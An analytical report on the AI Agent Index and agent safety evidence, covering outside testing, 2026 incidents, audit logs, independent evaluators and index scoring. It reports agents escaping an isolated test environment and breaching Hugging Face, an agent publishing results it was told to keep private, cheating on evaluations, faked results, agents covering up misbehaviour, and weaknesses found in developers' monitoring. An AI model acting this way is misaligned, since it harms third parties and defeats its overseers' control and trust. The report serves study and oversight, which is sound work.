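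The changes at Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic involve only three of the Index's 22 developers, so they can't update its totals and aren't evidence of a general move towards system cards for agents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists its latest cards and updates, including one dated 29 October 2026. Most are named after a model, such as GPT-6 Luna, and none of the latest is named after an agent. A business that wants to connect ChatGPT Work to its Slack messages and Google Drive would have to check whether the tests in a model's card included those connections.

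## Does the documentation match how agents behave?

Eight consumer agents in the 2025 Index have documented limits on what their tools can do, and seven have documented defences against prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues did not test whether any of these limits or defences work. Finding out requires tests, incident reports, the agents' logs, or access to a developer's internal records.

Outsiders have directly checked only a few of the thirty products. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve ChatGPT Agent's actions in its remote browser, although the product's documentation describes approval prompts. Cloudflare obtained evidence that Perplexity's service read pages that robots.txt barred. Most other evidence comes from models, research projects and unreleased agents, so it shows what can go wrong better than it shows how often a particular product departs from its documentation.

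### Tests by outsiders

The largest early test was a public competition, which Zou, Lin and colleagues describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Contestants tried to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by reading data without authorisation or making an illicit payment. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which over 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded.

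That rate understates the risk, because attackers can keep trying. In a benchmark built from the successful attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much harder to attack.

Developers have since replaced the models in that competition. In OpenAI's tests of August 2026, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. The contestants improvised against many systems, whereas OpenAI tested its own model with a different set of attacks, so the similar figures don't show that agents made no progress in a year. At either rate, a developer can truthfully document a defence against prompt injection in the guardrails field even though it fails about one time in thirty.

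The Index has capability benchmarks for nine products, but its annotators could record only the scores, not how the agents obtained them. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* There is no evidence that the nine agents in the Index cheated, but a reader can't rule it out from the scores alone.

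METR has also tested the systems that developers use to catch misbehaving agents. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, it reported a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities. Since one or two people could find these in three weeks, a developer's assurance that it monitors its agents is weak evidence that the monitoring works, unless test results support it. The Index has no field for this kind of monitoring. Its execution-monitoring field covers what a user can watch.

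### Incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was meant to be isolated, but they escaped. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both versions lacked guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

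The public first learned of the breach from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It announced this the next day.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach and reported in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early coverage presented the breach as cheating because Hugging Face held answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test scored them. Without the agents' messages and reasoning, outsiders would have had little basis for choosing between these explanations.

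The breach is most relevant to the sandboxing field, which has documentation for nine of the 30 products. That documentation describes how a sandbox is designed, and OpenAI's test environment was also designed to contain the agents. The incident would be hard to enter in the known-incidents field because OpenAI's five entries all describe products, and these agents were not part of any product.

A day before it announced the breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model that, among other things, published benchmark results on GitHub after OpenAI had instructed it to keep them private. The consequences were much less serious, but this is another case of an agent disregarding a typed instruction.

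Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, so the people who set them up share responsibility for the breaches. The earliest evaluations dated from April, so nearly four months may have passed before the public announcement.

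The Decoder reported that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Index lists incidents or reported concerns for eight products. The first figure counts incidents and the second products, and neither is a rate, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without trouble. Both depend on what developers and victims make public, although some laws now require developers to report the most serious incidents to a government.

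### Agents outside the Index

The Index covers only products available to the public, so it excludes the internal models in these incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception, because customers could use it, but only with guardrails. The breach shows what the model could do after OpenAI removed those guardrails, so it isn't evidence that a customer's ChatGPT agent would attack another company.

Removing guardrails is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. But it makes isolating the test much more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Hugging Face was in a similar position to Anna Berg, who never chose the agent that sent her another customer's passport number.

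Internal use is also growing. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. An agent in that role could quietly alter an experiment or hide an inconvenient result without any customer seeing it.

A few months before the breach, METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess internal agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which they would run in ways their developers had not authorised. METR did not think the agents could make such deployments very hard to shut down, but expected this to become considerably easier for them in the following months.

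The July attack makes METR's assessment look more realistic, since hundreds of agents cooperated for days in a way OpenAI had not intended. It doesn't directly confirm METR's forecast, because attacking another company is different from hiding from one's own developer. The Index contains nothing that could have provided a similar warning.

### Can anyone reconstruct what an agent did?

After an incident, investigators depend on the records the agent left. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) sets out five conditions a record must meet before anyone can use it to judge an agent's conduct. Its main example closely resembles the travel agency's: an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient complains that the email contained something it shouldn't have.

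| Condition | What an investigator would ask about Anna Berg's email | How the record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which customer record did the agent open, and what did it send? | It lists a database search but not the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | Was this the first attempt, or a retry after a block? | It omits retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the email break the agency's rules? | It lacks information that the rule depends on |
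| Responsibility attribution | Did the agency's instructions, the platform or the lookup tool cause the mistake? | It identifies only the last program to act |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the record since? | Anyone with access can edit it without leaving a trace |

A log can show whether an agent followed a policy only if it records what the policy requires. Suppose an agency requires an employee to approve every email that contains a passport number. An investigator could conclude that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the investigator can only reach the third conclusion, however many entries the log has.

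The Index's execution-monitoring field doesn't cover most of this. It can show that a product provides detailed traces, but not whether they include blocked attempts or whether someone could edit them. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" on which developers would answer one question about each condition and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A future index could include these answers, although they would still be the developers' own claims.

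#### The scan of six projects

To show that auditability is a practical problem, Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan inspected their code without running the agents. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 (44%) critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

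The scan is weak evidence about commercial agents because the six projects are not a sample of commercial products. Some are not really products. Generative Agents simulates human behaviour, and MLAgentBench tests how well agents run machine-learning experiments. All thirty systems in the 2025 Index come from companies, and 23 are fully closed source, so outsiders couldn't repeat the scan on most of them. The scan therefore can't show whether commercial developers have better or worse logs and checks than a research group that shares its code.

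The findings are also about security and only indirectly about records. An unchecked input might let an attacker take over a tool while the log records every step correctly, and a project with no security findings might keep no logs. Nian and colleagues call the scan a "lower bound" on the problem, which seems too strong, because a code scanner can report flaws that nobody could exploit. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built the scanner themselves and that independent replication would strengthen their case.

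The total of 617 doesn't establish how common these flaws are either, since a large project has more code in which to find them. A fairer test would be to give several commercial agents the same task, introduce a known violation, and ask an independent investigator to work out what happened from the logs. Nian and colleagues have not yet done a complete audit of this kind on any system.

#### Better records

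They have stronger evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. Their program Aegis sits between the model and its tools, and allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also signs each record and links it to the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

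Forty-eight attacks are too few to establish that Aegis is dependable. If each attack had a 6% chance of getting through, all 48 would fail about one time in 20. The small delay is the more useful result, because it makes slowness a weaker excuse for keeping poor records. Aegis still records only part of the chain of responsibility. If one agent delegates a task to another, the record may identify the second agent but not the first.

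When logs are missing, investigators can sometimes recover a little information from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that puts a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all information about the agents' identities, this fell to between 22% and 24%. Even perfect attribution would only show which agent wrote a passage, such as one containing a passport number, not which customer record the agent had opened.

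The agent may also tamper with the evidence, so a log that it can edit may be least reliable in the cases where an investigator needs it. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect monitoring tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it. An agent's own account ranks lowest. Logs controlled by the provider rank higher because the agent can't change them, though the provider still can. Records with an outside witness rank above those because they expose later changes. The top grade requires hardware or similar protection that also prevents anyone from fabricating the record.

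A tamper-proof record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a monitoring service that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of each page. Correct signatures on those readings would have proved nothing about the rest of each page. In the travel agency's case, a signed log of sent emails would prove that the passport number went to Anna Berg, but it would not show why the agent chose the wrong record.

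A second AI system may not catch the first one's mistakes. If an agent and an AI auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, this is 4% if their misses are unrelated, 12% if *ρ* is 0.5, and 20% if they always miss the same faults, in which case the auditor catches nothing the agent missed. Two systems built on the same foundation model are more likely to miss the same faults, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of Claude to classify Claude's tool calls.

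Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assumed the values for shared failures and for how often an internal team would report a problem, so the figure illustrates how badly such audits could perform but doesn't measure any company's audits.

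### What assessors can learn from inside

Logs alone cannot answer some questions about how agents behave. After the Hugging Face breach, METR argued that outside researchers should lead or review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The researchers could then check whether the agents would repeat the behaviour and whether something in their training had encouraged it.

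On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers undergoing outside assessment should allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews matter because an employee may know that a test was rushed or that colleagues ignored a warning, and no log would record either. Disclosing limits on access helps readers interpret the findings. If METR reports no problem with a model's training, for example, readers need to know whether it saw the training data.

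Anthropic announced the next day that it had started giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The arrangement lets people outside the company check that material.

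Other assessors get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, ten days before Anthropic's announcement, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

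OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer and whether its safeguards would detect this. The team will test specific claims, such as the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims in this way. The approach suits the problem well because evidence can disprove a precise claim but rarely a general description of a safety process.

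Apollo's terms for interviews may be more restrictive than METR's proposal would recommend. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

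Both companies also choose their own assessors. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings. These conditions would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an assessor that wants to be invited back may still hesitate to publish a damaging report. Ghanem and Al-Bander reserve their highest grade of independence for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the company they audit and who have enforceable rights of access.

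There may also be too few people qualified to assess agents. Business Standard reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers. The current agreements cover a handful of large AI companies, and a business that buys an agent from HubSpot or n8n can't expect a similar assessment of it soon.

Even at Anthropic, METR has no access to customer data. This protects customers' privacy, but it means METR can investigate only how an agent behaved inside Anthropic, not at a travel agency. To find out why Anna Berg received another customer's passport number, an investigator would still need the logs that the agency and HubSpot had kept.

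## How reliable and valid are the entries?

The travel agency might be able to learn from its logs why Anna Berg received another customer's passport number. A business that is still choosing an agent has no logs and may use the AI Agent Index instead, so it matters whether the entries are reliable and valid. An entry is reliable if another researcher, working from the same sources, would write the same thing. It is valid if it measures what its heading names. An entry can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten researchers might all cite the Opus 4.5 system card in Claude Code's field for internal safety evaluations, but that card mainly describes a model, so their agreement would not show that the agent itself had been tested.

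### Checks on the annotations

Staufer and colleagues developed their instructions for annotators through calibration exercises and revised them to keep annotation consistent. Second annotators reviewed the work and found 37 discrepancies in 1,350 entries, and the team resolved these through discussion.

The second annotators' review found 37 discrepancies in 1,350 entries, which implies 97.3% agreement. This is limited evidence of reliability because they reviewed existing entries, and someone who agrees with "None found" has not necessarily repeated the search. Many of the entries are also easy, such as a product's name or website. If all 37 discrepancies were in the fields on autonomy, ecosystem interaction and safety, the discrepancy rate in those fields would be 7.3% (37 of 510). If they were all in the safety fields, it would be 15.4% (37 of 240). The paper doesn't report where they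 were, or how large a difference had to be to count as a discrepancy.

Each annotator was responsible for particular fields, so one person's generous reading can affect a whole column. If the annotator for third-party testing counts tests of a model as tests of the product that uses it, the same leniency applies to all thirty products, and comparisons between them may still look consistent.

The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check the entries. For each product and field, the model searched the web for primary sources, such as documentation and press releases. In a second call, it drafted an entry with a confidence rating and a list of discrepancies. An annotator then compared this draft with the existing entry, checked the sources and made any changes.

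Using a model to look for documents that people had missed was sensible, but the prompts included the existing entry, so this was not an independent second coding. The researchers haven't published how many entries they changed as a result. The model also came from OpenAI, which makes five of the thirty products. Checking the model's sources by hand guards against false claims, but would not reveal whether it finds OpenAI's documents more easily than a competitor's.

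### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that two people will often agree by luck if nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two annotators separately record whether each of 30 products has a published safety test, and get these results:

| | Second annotator: present | Second annotator: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: present | 2 | 1 |
| First annotator: absent | 1 | 26 |

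They agree on 28 of 30 products, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.93. But each of them answers "present" for only 10% of products. If they handed out those answers at random, they would both say "present" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "absent" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Their expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is therefore 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

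κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.933 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.63

Raw agreement would still be 93% even if the annotators never agreed on a single "present". For example, if both marked the same 28 products "absent" and each marked a different one of the other two "present", kappa would be about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. With the same raw agreement, kappa would be 0.87 if they agreed that 14 products had a test and 14 did not.

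Several of the Index's main findings are about rare features, such as documented third-party testing, which three products have. A couple of disagreements about which products have such a feature could change these findings but would hardly affect the overall agreement rate.

The 37 discrepancies alone are not enough to calculate kappa. It requires two separate sets of answers sorted into categories, but most entries in the Index are free text. Cihon and colleagues published kappa figures for their autonomy scores. The Index's researchers could do something similar by having two people independently code the safety fields for all thirty products, which would take 240 extra entries.

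### Corrections from developers

The researchers emailed the developers a link to the draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. The email explained what "None found" meant, so a developer with a public test report could easily have pointed to it. According to the AI Agent Index, 23% responded, and only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments.

The 23% response rate could mean seven of the 30 products or five of the 22 developers. Either way, it is lower than the first edition's 36%. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the first edition's inclusion of academic groups, which often replied. The four weeks allowed for replies also included Christmas and New Year, which probably lowered the rate.

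The lack of a reply from the other developers does not confirm their entries. They might have found nothing to correct, or the email might never have reached anyone who knew the answers. The corrections are also likely to be one-sided. A developer has a good reason to report a safety test that the researchers missed, but little reason to point out that a test they credited covered only its model, not the agent.

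The researchers promised to keep the correspondence confidential, which may have encouraged developers to be candid. Confidentiality also means readers can't tell which entries a developer has checked. The researchers could usefully have published the number of corrections, and whether each made the product look better or worse, without identifying anyone.

### What a blank entry is evidence of

"None found" is usually much better evidence that a developer has published nothing than that it has done nothing.

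If 30 of 100 hypothetical products had published safety results and annotators found 90% of those results, they would fill in 27 entries and leave 73 blank. Only three of the 73 blanks (4%) would be mistakes. Even if annotators found just 60% of the published results, 12 of 82 blanks (15%) would be mistakes.

Now suppose the developers of 50 of the 100 products test them but publish results for only 15. Even annotators who never missed a document would leave 85 entries blank, though 35 of those products (41%) had been tested. A blank entry would therefore lower the probability that a product had been tested only from 50% to 41%. Perplexity's audit of Comet is a real example of testing that went unpublished.

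The researchers counted five products with known incidents or reported concerns in the paper's February version and eight in the May version, as of the same cutoff date. Unless they broadened what they counted, they missed three of the eight the first time. Incidents are probably harder to find than system cards, because they are reported in the news and on security firms' blogs as well as in developers' documentation. But the omission is a good reason not to treat "None found" in the incidents field as a clean record.

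The paper's chart of all 1,350 entries also uses the same colour for "None found" and "None" (confirmed absence). A developer that openly states that its agent has no sandbox therefore looks the same as one that has said nothing, even though its disclosure is useful to customers.

### Incidents and benchmarks in the safety total

The finding that 135 of 240 safety entries (56%) have no public information depends on two questionable fields, known incidents and capability benchmarks. The published counts suggest that the total counts having no known incidents as missing information. A field can't have more blank entries than there are products without that item, so the other seven fields have at most 134 blanks: 9 for guardrails, 21 for sandboxing, 23 for types of risk, 25 for internal results, 23 for third-party testing, 21 for benchmarks and 12 for bug bounties. At least one of the 135 blanks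 must therefore be in the incident field. If "None found" counts as missing for one product, it presumably does for all of them.

The margin is narrow, so a small error in any of these counts could invalidate the argument. But the denominator also supports the argument, because 240 is eight fields, including the incident field, for each of thirty products. The full annotations are public on Zenodo, a research data archive, so anyone can check the count entry by entry.

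Staufer and colleagues found information in only one of Manus's eight safety fields. Manus is also one of the eight products with a recorded incident or concern, so its one filled field must be the incident field. Moonshot AI's Kimi also has one filled field, but it is not on the list of products with incidents. Because Staufer and colleagues count incidents as safety information, they treat the two products as tied for the least, even though Manus's only entry records an incident or concern.

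The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* page has "None found" in six safety fields, including known incidents. If a security researcher published a serious flaw in the product, the incidents field would be filled in, so a more complete entry does not necessarily mean a safer product.

The table shows how much the treatment of these fields matters. Only the first row is from the paper. The other rows are new calculations that subtract the 22 products without a recorded incident. The last row also subtracts the 21 without capability benchmarks.

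| Treatment of the safety fields | Entries without information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All eight fields, as published | 135 of 240 | 56% |
| All eight, with "no incident found" counted as information | 113 of 240 | 47% |
| Seven fields, without incidents | 113 of 210 | 54% |
| Six fields, without incidents or benchmarks | 92 of 180 | 51% |

The recalculated figures are minimums because they assume that every product without an incident or benchmark has a blank entry. Some of these entries may contain other text, such as a benchmark that doesn't test coding or computer use. Fewer blanks would then come out of the total, and the remaining share would be higher.

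About half the entries are still blank when both fields are excluded. But the claim that "most safety fields have no information" could become false if the researchers treated the absence of incidents differently. The findings for individual fields are more robust because they don't depend on that choice. Twenty-five products have no published internal results, and 23 have no information on third-party testing.

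Counting capability benchmarks as safety information makes the products that have them look better than they should. But 21 of the 30 products have none, so including the field makes the group as a whole look slightly worse.

### The February and May versions

Several counts changed between the February and May versions of the paper, although the products and the cutoff date did not.

| Measure | February | May |
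|---|---|---|
| Entries without information, all fields | 198 of 1,350 (14.7%) | 227 of 1,350 (16.8%) |
| Safety entries without information | 133 of 240 (55%) | 135 of 240 (56%) |
| Enterprise agents, safety entries | 67 of 104 (64%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents, safety entries | 25 of 40 (63%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents, safety entries | 41 of 96 (43%) | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Products with incidents or concerns | 5 | 8 |

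The February version of the paper swapped the labels for browser and enterprise agents, which made browser agents appear to have more missing safety information. Its caption listed 67 of 104 entries as missing for browser agents and 25 of 40 for enterprise agents. Each agent has eight safety fields, so the 13 enterprise agents have 104 entries and the five browser agents have 40. The figure of 67 of 104 must therefore belong to enterprise agents. With the labels corrected, enterprise agents had the highest share of missing entries in both versions. The table above uses the correct labels.

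The remaining changes to the safety fields are small. The increase in missing information came almost entirely from the other fields, where blank entries rose from 65 to 92. Staufer and colleagues don't explain this increase. They may have reclassified entries such as "Not applicable", or removed text that didn't answer the question. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported 200 missing entries in February, which is probably 198 rounded up.

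The three products added to the incident count are Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow. If their incident entries were blank in February, filling them should have reduced the number of blank safety entries by three. The number rose by two, so in that case at least five other safety entries must have become blank. Or the incidents might have been in the data all along, and the researchers miscounted them in the text.

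The additions also weaken the paper's conclusion, stated in both versions, that documented incidents are concentrated in browser agents. In February, two of the five affected products were browser agents. In May, two of the eight were, along with three chat agents and three enterprise agents. Browser agents still have the highest rate (two of five, compared with three of 12 chat agents and three of 13 enterprise agents), but an incident in one more chat agent would raise that group's rate to 33%. That is too close to the browser agents' 40% to support a strong claim about a group of five.

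Some fractions changed only because the denominator did. In February, the paper reported that 8 of 30 agents (27%) worked through connectors to customer-record systems. In May, it reported 8 of 13 (62%), because all eight are enterprise agents.

### Inconsistent classifications

The paper's text on autonomy treats Browser Use as a browser agent, but its chart of safety fields lists it as an enterprise agent, as does the home page of the index that Casper and colleagues founded. The home page lists five browser agents: Mobile-Agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon and Comet. The paper finds that users can't intervene in two of the five browser agents, but one of the two it names is Browser Use, so only Comet is among the home page's five.

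The official classification may also explain why the number of browser agents that can ask the user before high-risk steps, such as payments, is four. If Browser Use is not one of the five browser agents, Comet is the only one that never involves the user, and the other four can all ask.

Browser Use's name and function still suggest that it belongs with the browser agents. Moving it there would leave browser agents with 30 of 48 safety entries blank (63%), including Browser Use's six, and enterprise agents with 63 of 96 (66%). Enterprise agents would still have the higher share of blanks, but the gap would shrink from about six percentage points to three.

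The conflict over the number of agent-specific system cards is harder to settle. The findings count four, while the case study of ChatGPT Agent counts two. Both counts appear in both the February and May versions, so a correction between versions can't explain the difference. The case study may use a stricter definition, but the paper doesn't give one. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, 31% have a card by the first count and 15% by the second.

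The paper's text counts 15 products with a safety framework and 10 without, which leaves out five of the 30. A chart in the paper helps account for them. It shows frameworks for 76% of the 21 American products (16), 40% of the five Chinese products (2) and 75% of the other four (3), or 21 in total. But the text and the chart's caption list only one Chinese developer, Z.ai, as having a framework, which would make the total 20 and match the count of 10 without one.

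The five unexplained products therefore probably have some kind of framework, and the chart's figure for China is probably one too high. If so, two thirds of the products have a framework, not half. The researchers may have had a reason to exclude these five from the text, such as documents that were too general, but a reader can't tell what criterion they used.

### Comparing the two editions

Staufer and colleagues describe the 2025 edition as "a revision rather than a reiteration" of the first. It uses different selection rules, and only nine fields carried over unchanged.

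Comparing percentages between the editions can be misleading. In the first edition, Casper and colleagues found published internal safety evaluations for five of 67 systems, or 7.5%. The second edition has results for five of 30, or 16.7%. It excludes academic projects and many smaller developers, which were less likely to publish such evaluations, so the percentage could have risen even if no company had changed what it published.

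The 2025 researchers see two patterns in both editions, poor disclosure about safety and a growing rate of new releases. The disclosure pattern is reasonably convincing because it appears under two different sets of rules. The evidence for a growing release rate is weaker because companies withdraw or replace older products, so any list of products available on a given date will contain many recent ones. The figure of 24 out of 30 for 2024 and 2025 also includes older products that received major updates in those years.

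To measure a trend, researchers would need to code the same products at two dates under the same definitions. They could do this for products that appear in both editions by using archived web pages from 2024, if they exist. This will be easier for a future edition, because the researchers archived the sources they linked to in 2025.

Because there are so few products, recoding one moves a percentage of all thirty by 3.3 points, of the 13 enterprise agents by 7.7 points, and of the five browser agents by 20 points. Recoding a company-wide document can have a larger effect. If the researchers changed their minds about whether OpenAI's framework qualifies, all five OpenAI entries could change together, which would move the overall figure by 17 points. Reporting the number of developers next to the number of products would let readers see when a single company had caused a change of that size.

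## Should an index give scores?

The AI Agent Index contains roughly 16,000 words of entries on thirty agents but doesn't rank them, so readers who want to know which has the best safety record have to work it out themselves. Two other projects do score AI companies. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. Neither scores agents, but both provide evidence about the effects of scoring.

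### How the two scored indexes work

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) describe a composite index as a way to measure something complex by adding up many simple indicators. Their *Foundation Model Transparency Index* has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its use after release. Each "yes" earns one point, so the maximum is 100. Each company receives a score based mostly on its flagship model.

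For the first edition, the researchers used only public information and sent draft scores to all ten developers, and eight contested some of them. Since 2024, they have asked companies to submit their own reports. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) received seven reports and wrote six more about companies that didn't take part. Two researchers independently scored each indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, and their responses often led to longer discussions by email or video call.

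The final scores were on average 9.71 points higher than the drafts, a large difference compared with the gaps in the middle of the ranking, where Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. A company that didn't respond could easily have ended up a few places lower. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two start-ups that sell models to businesses. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14.

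The AI Safety Index relies much more on judgement. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent a 35-question survey, which five companies answered.

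Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converts these grades to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Companies can add information through the survey, but the published method has no step for contesting a grade.

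Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta got a D+ (1.32), while Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The reviewers received their evidence before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect that incident.

| | AI Agent Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
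|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 30 products | 13 companies, mainly through their flagship models | 9 companies |
| Evidence | Public documents and developers' corrections | Companies' reports, or public documents if they sent none | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a survey |
| Output | 45 descriptive fields | A score out of 100 | Six domain grades and an overall grade |

The difference in units limits what a buyer can learn from the scores. OpenAI has five products in the AI Agent Index but only one score in each of the two indexes that give scores. HubSpot isn't in either of those two, so the travel agency couldn't have used them to assess Breeze.

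### Choosing the weights

Suppose a new index rates two agents from 0 to 10 on third-party testing and stop functions. Agent A has had thorough outside tests, but its only stop control shuts down every run at once, so it gets 9 for testing and 2 for stopping. Agent B has had one brief outside test, but its users can stop any single run, so it gets 5 and 8. If testing has weight *w*, each agent's total is *w* × testing + (1 − *w*) × stopping.

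| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing 70%, stopping 30% | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Testing 30%, stopping 70% | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Exchanging the weights makes the agents change places, although nothing about either agent has changed. They tie when testing has a weight of 60%.

Both sets of weights are reasonable, but for different users. If the travel agency's agent answers emails overnight, nobody is awake to press a stop button, so the agency should probably care more about testing. Someone who watches an agent fill a shopping basket may prefer the better stop control. If an index publishes only one total, its weights have to favor one of these users over the other.

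Giving everything equal weight is also a choice. The 2025 transparency index has 12 indicators on how companies acquire training data and five on risks, so data acquisition can earn a company more than twice as many points as risks can. The AI Safety Index counts each domain equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four. Reviewers may each weight the indicators within a domain differently, and readers can't see how.

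### What a total hides

Two companies can have nearly the same total for very different reasons. In the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but they had the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 47 points, OpenAI earned 25 and DeepSeek 22. OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards, and DeepSeek more about the computing power behind its model. A reader who cares about only one of these subjects would learn almost nothing about it from the totals.

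A high rating in one area can also make up for a complete failure in another. If Agent A had no stop control, it would still score 6.3 with the first set of weights, ahead of Agent B. An index could avoid this by failing any agent without a stop control, or by multiplying the ratings instead of adding them, so that a zero for stopping makes the total zero.

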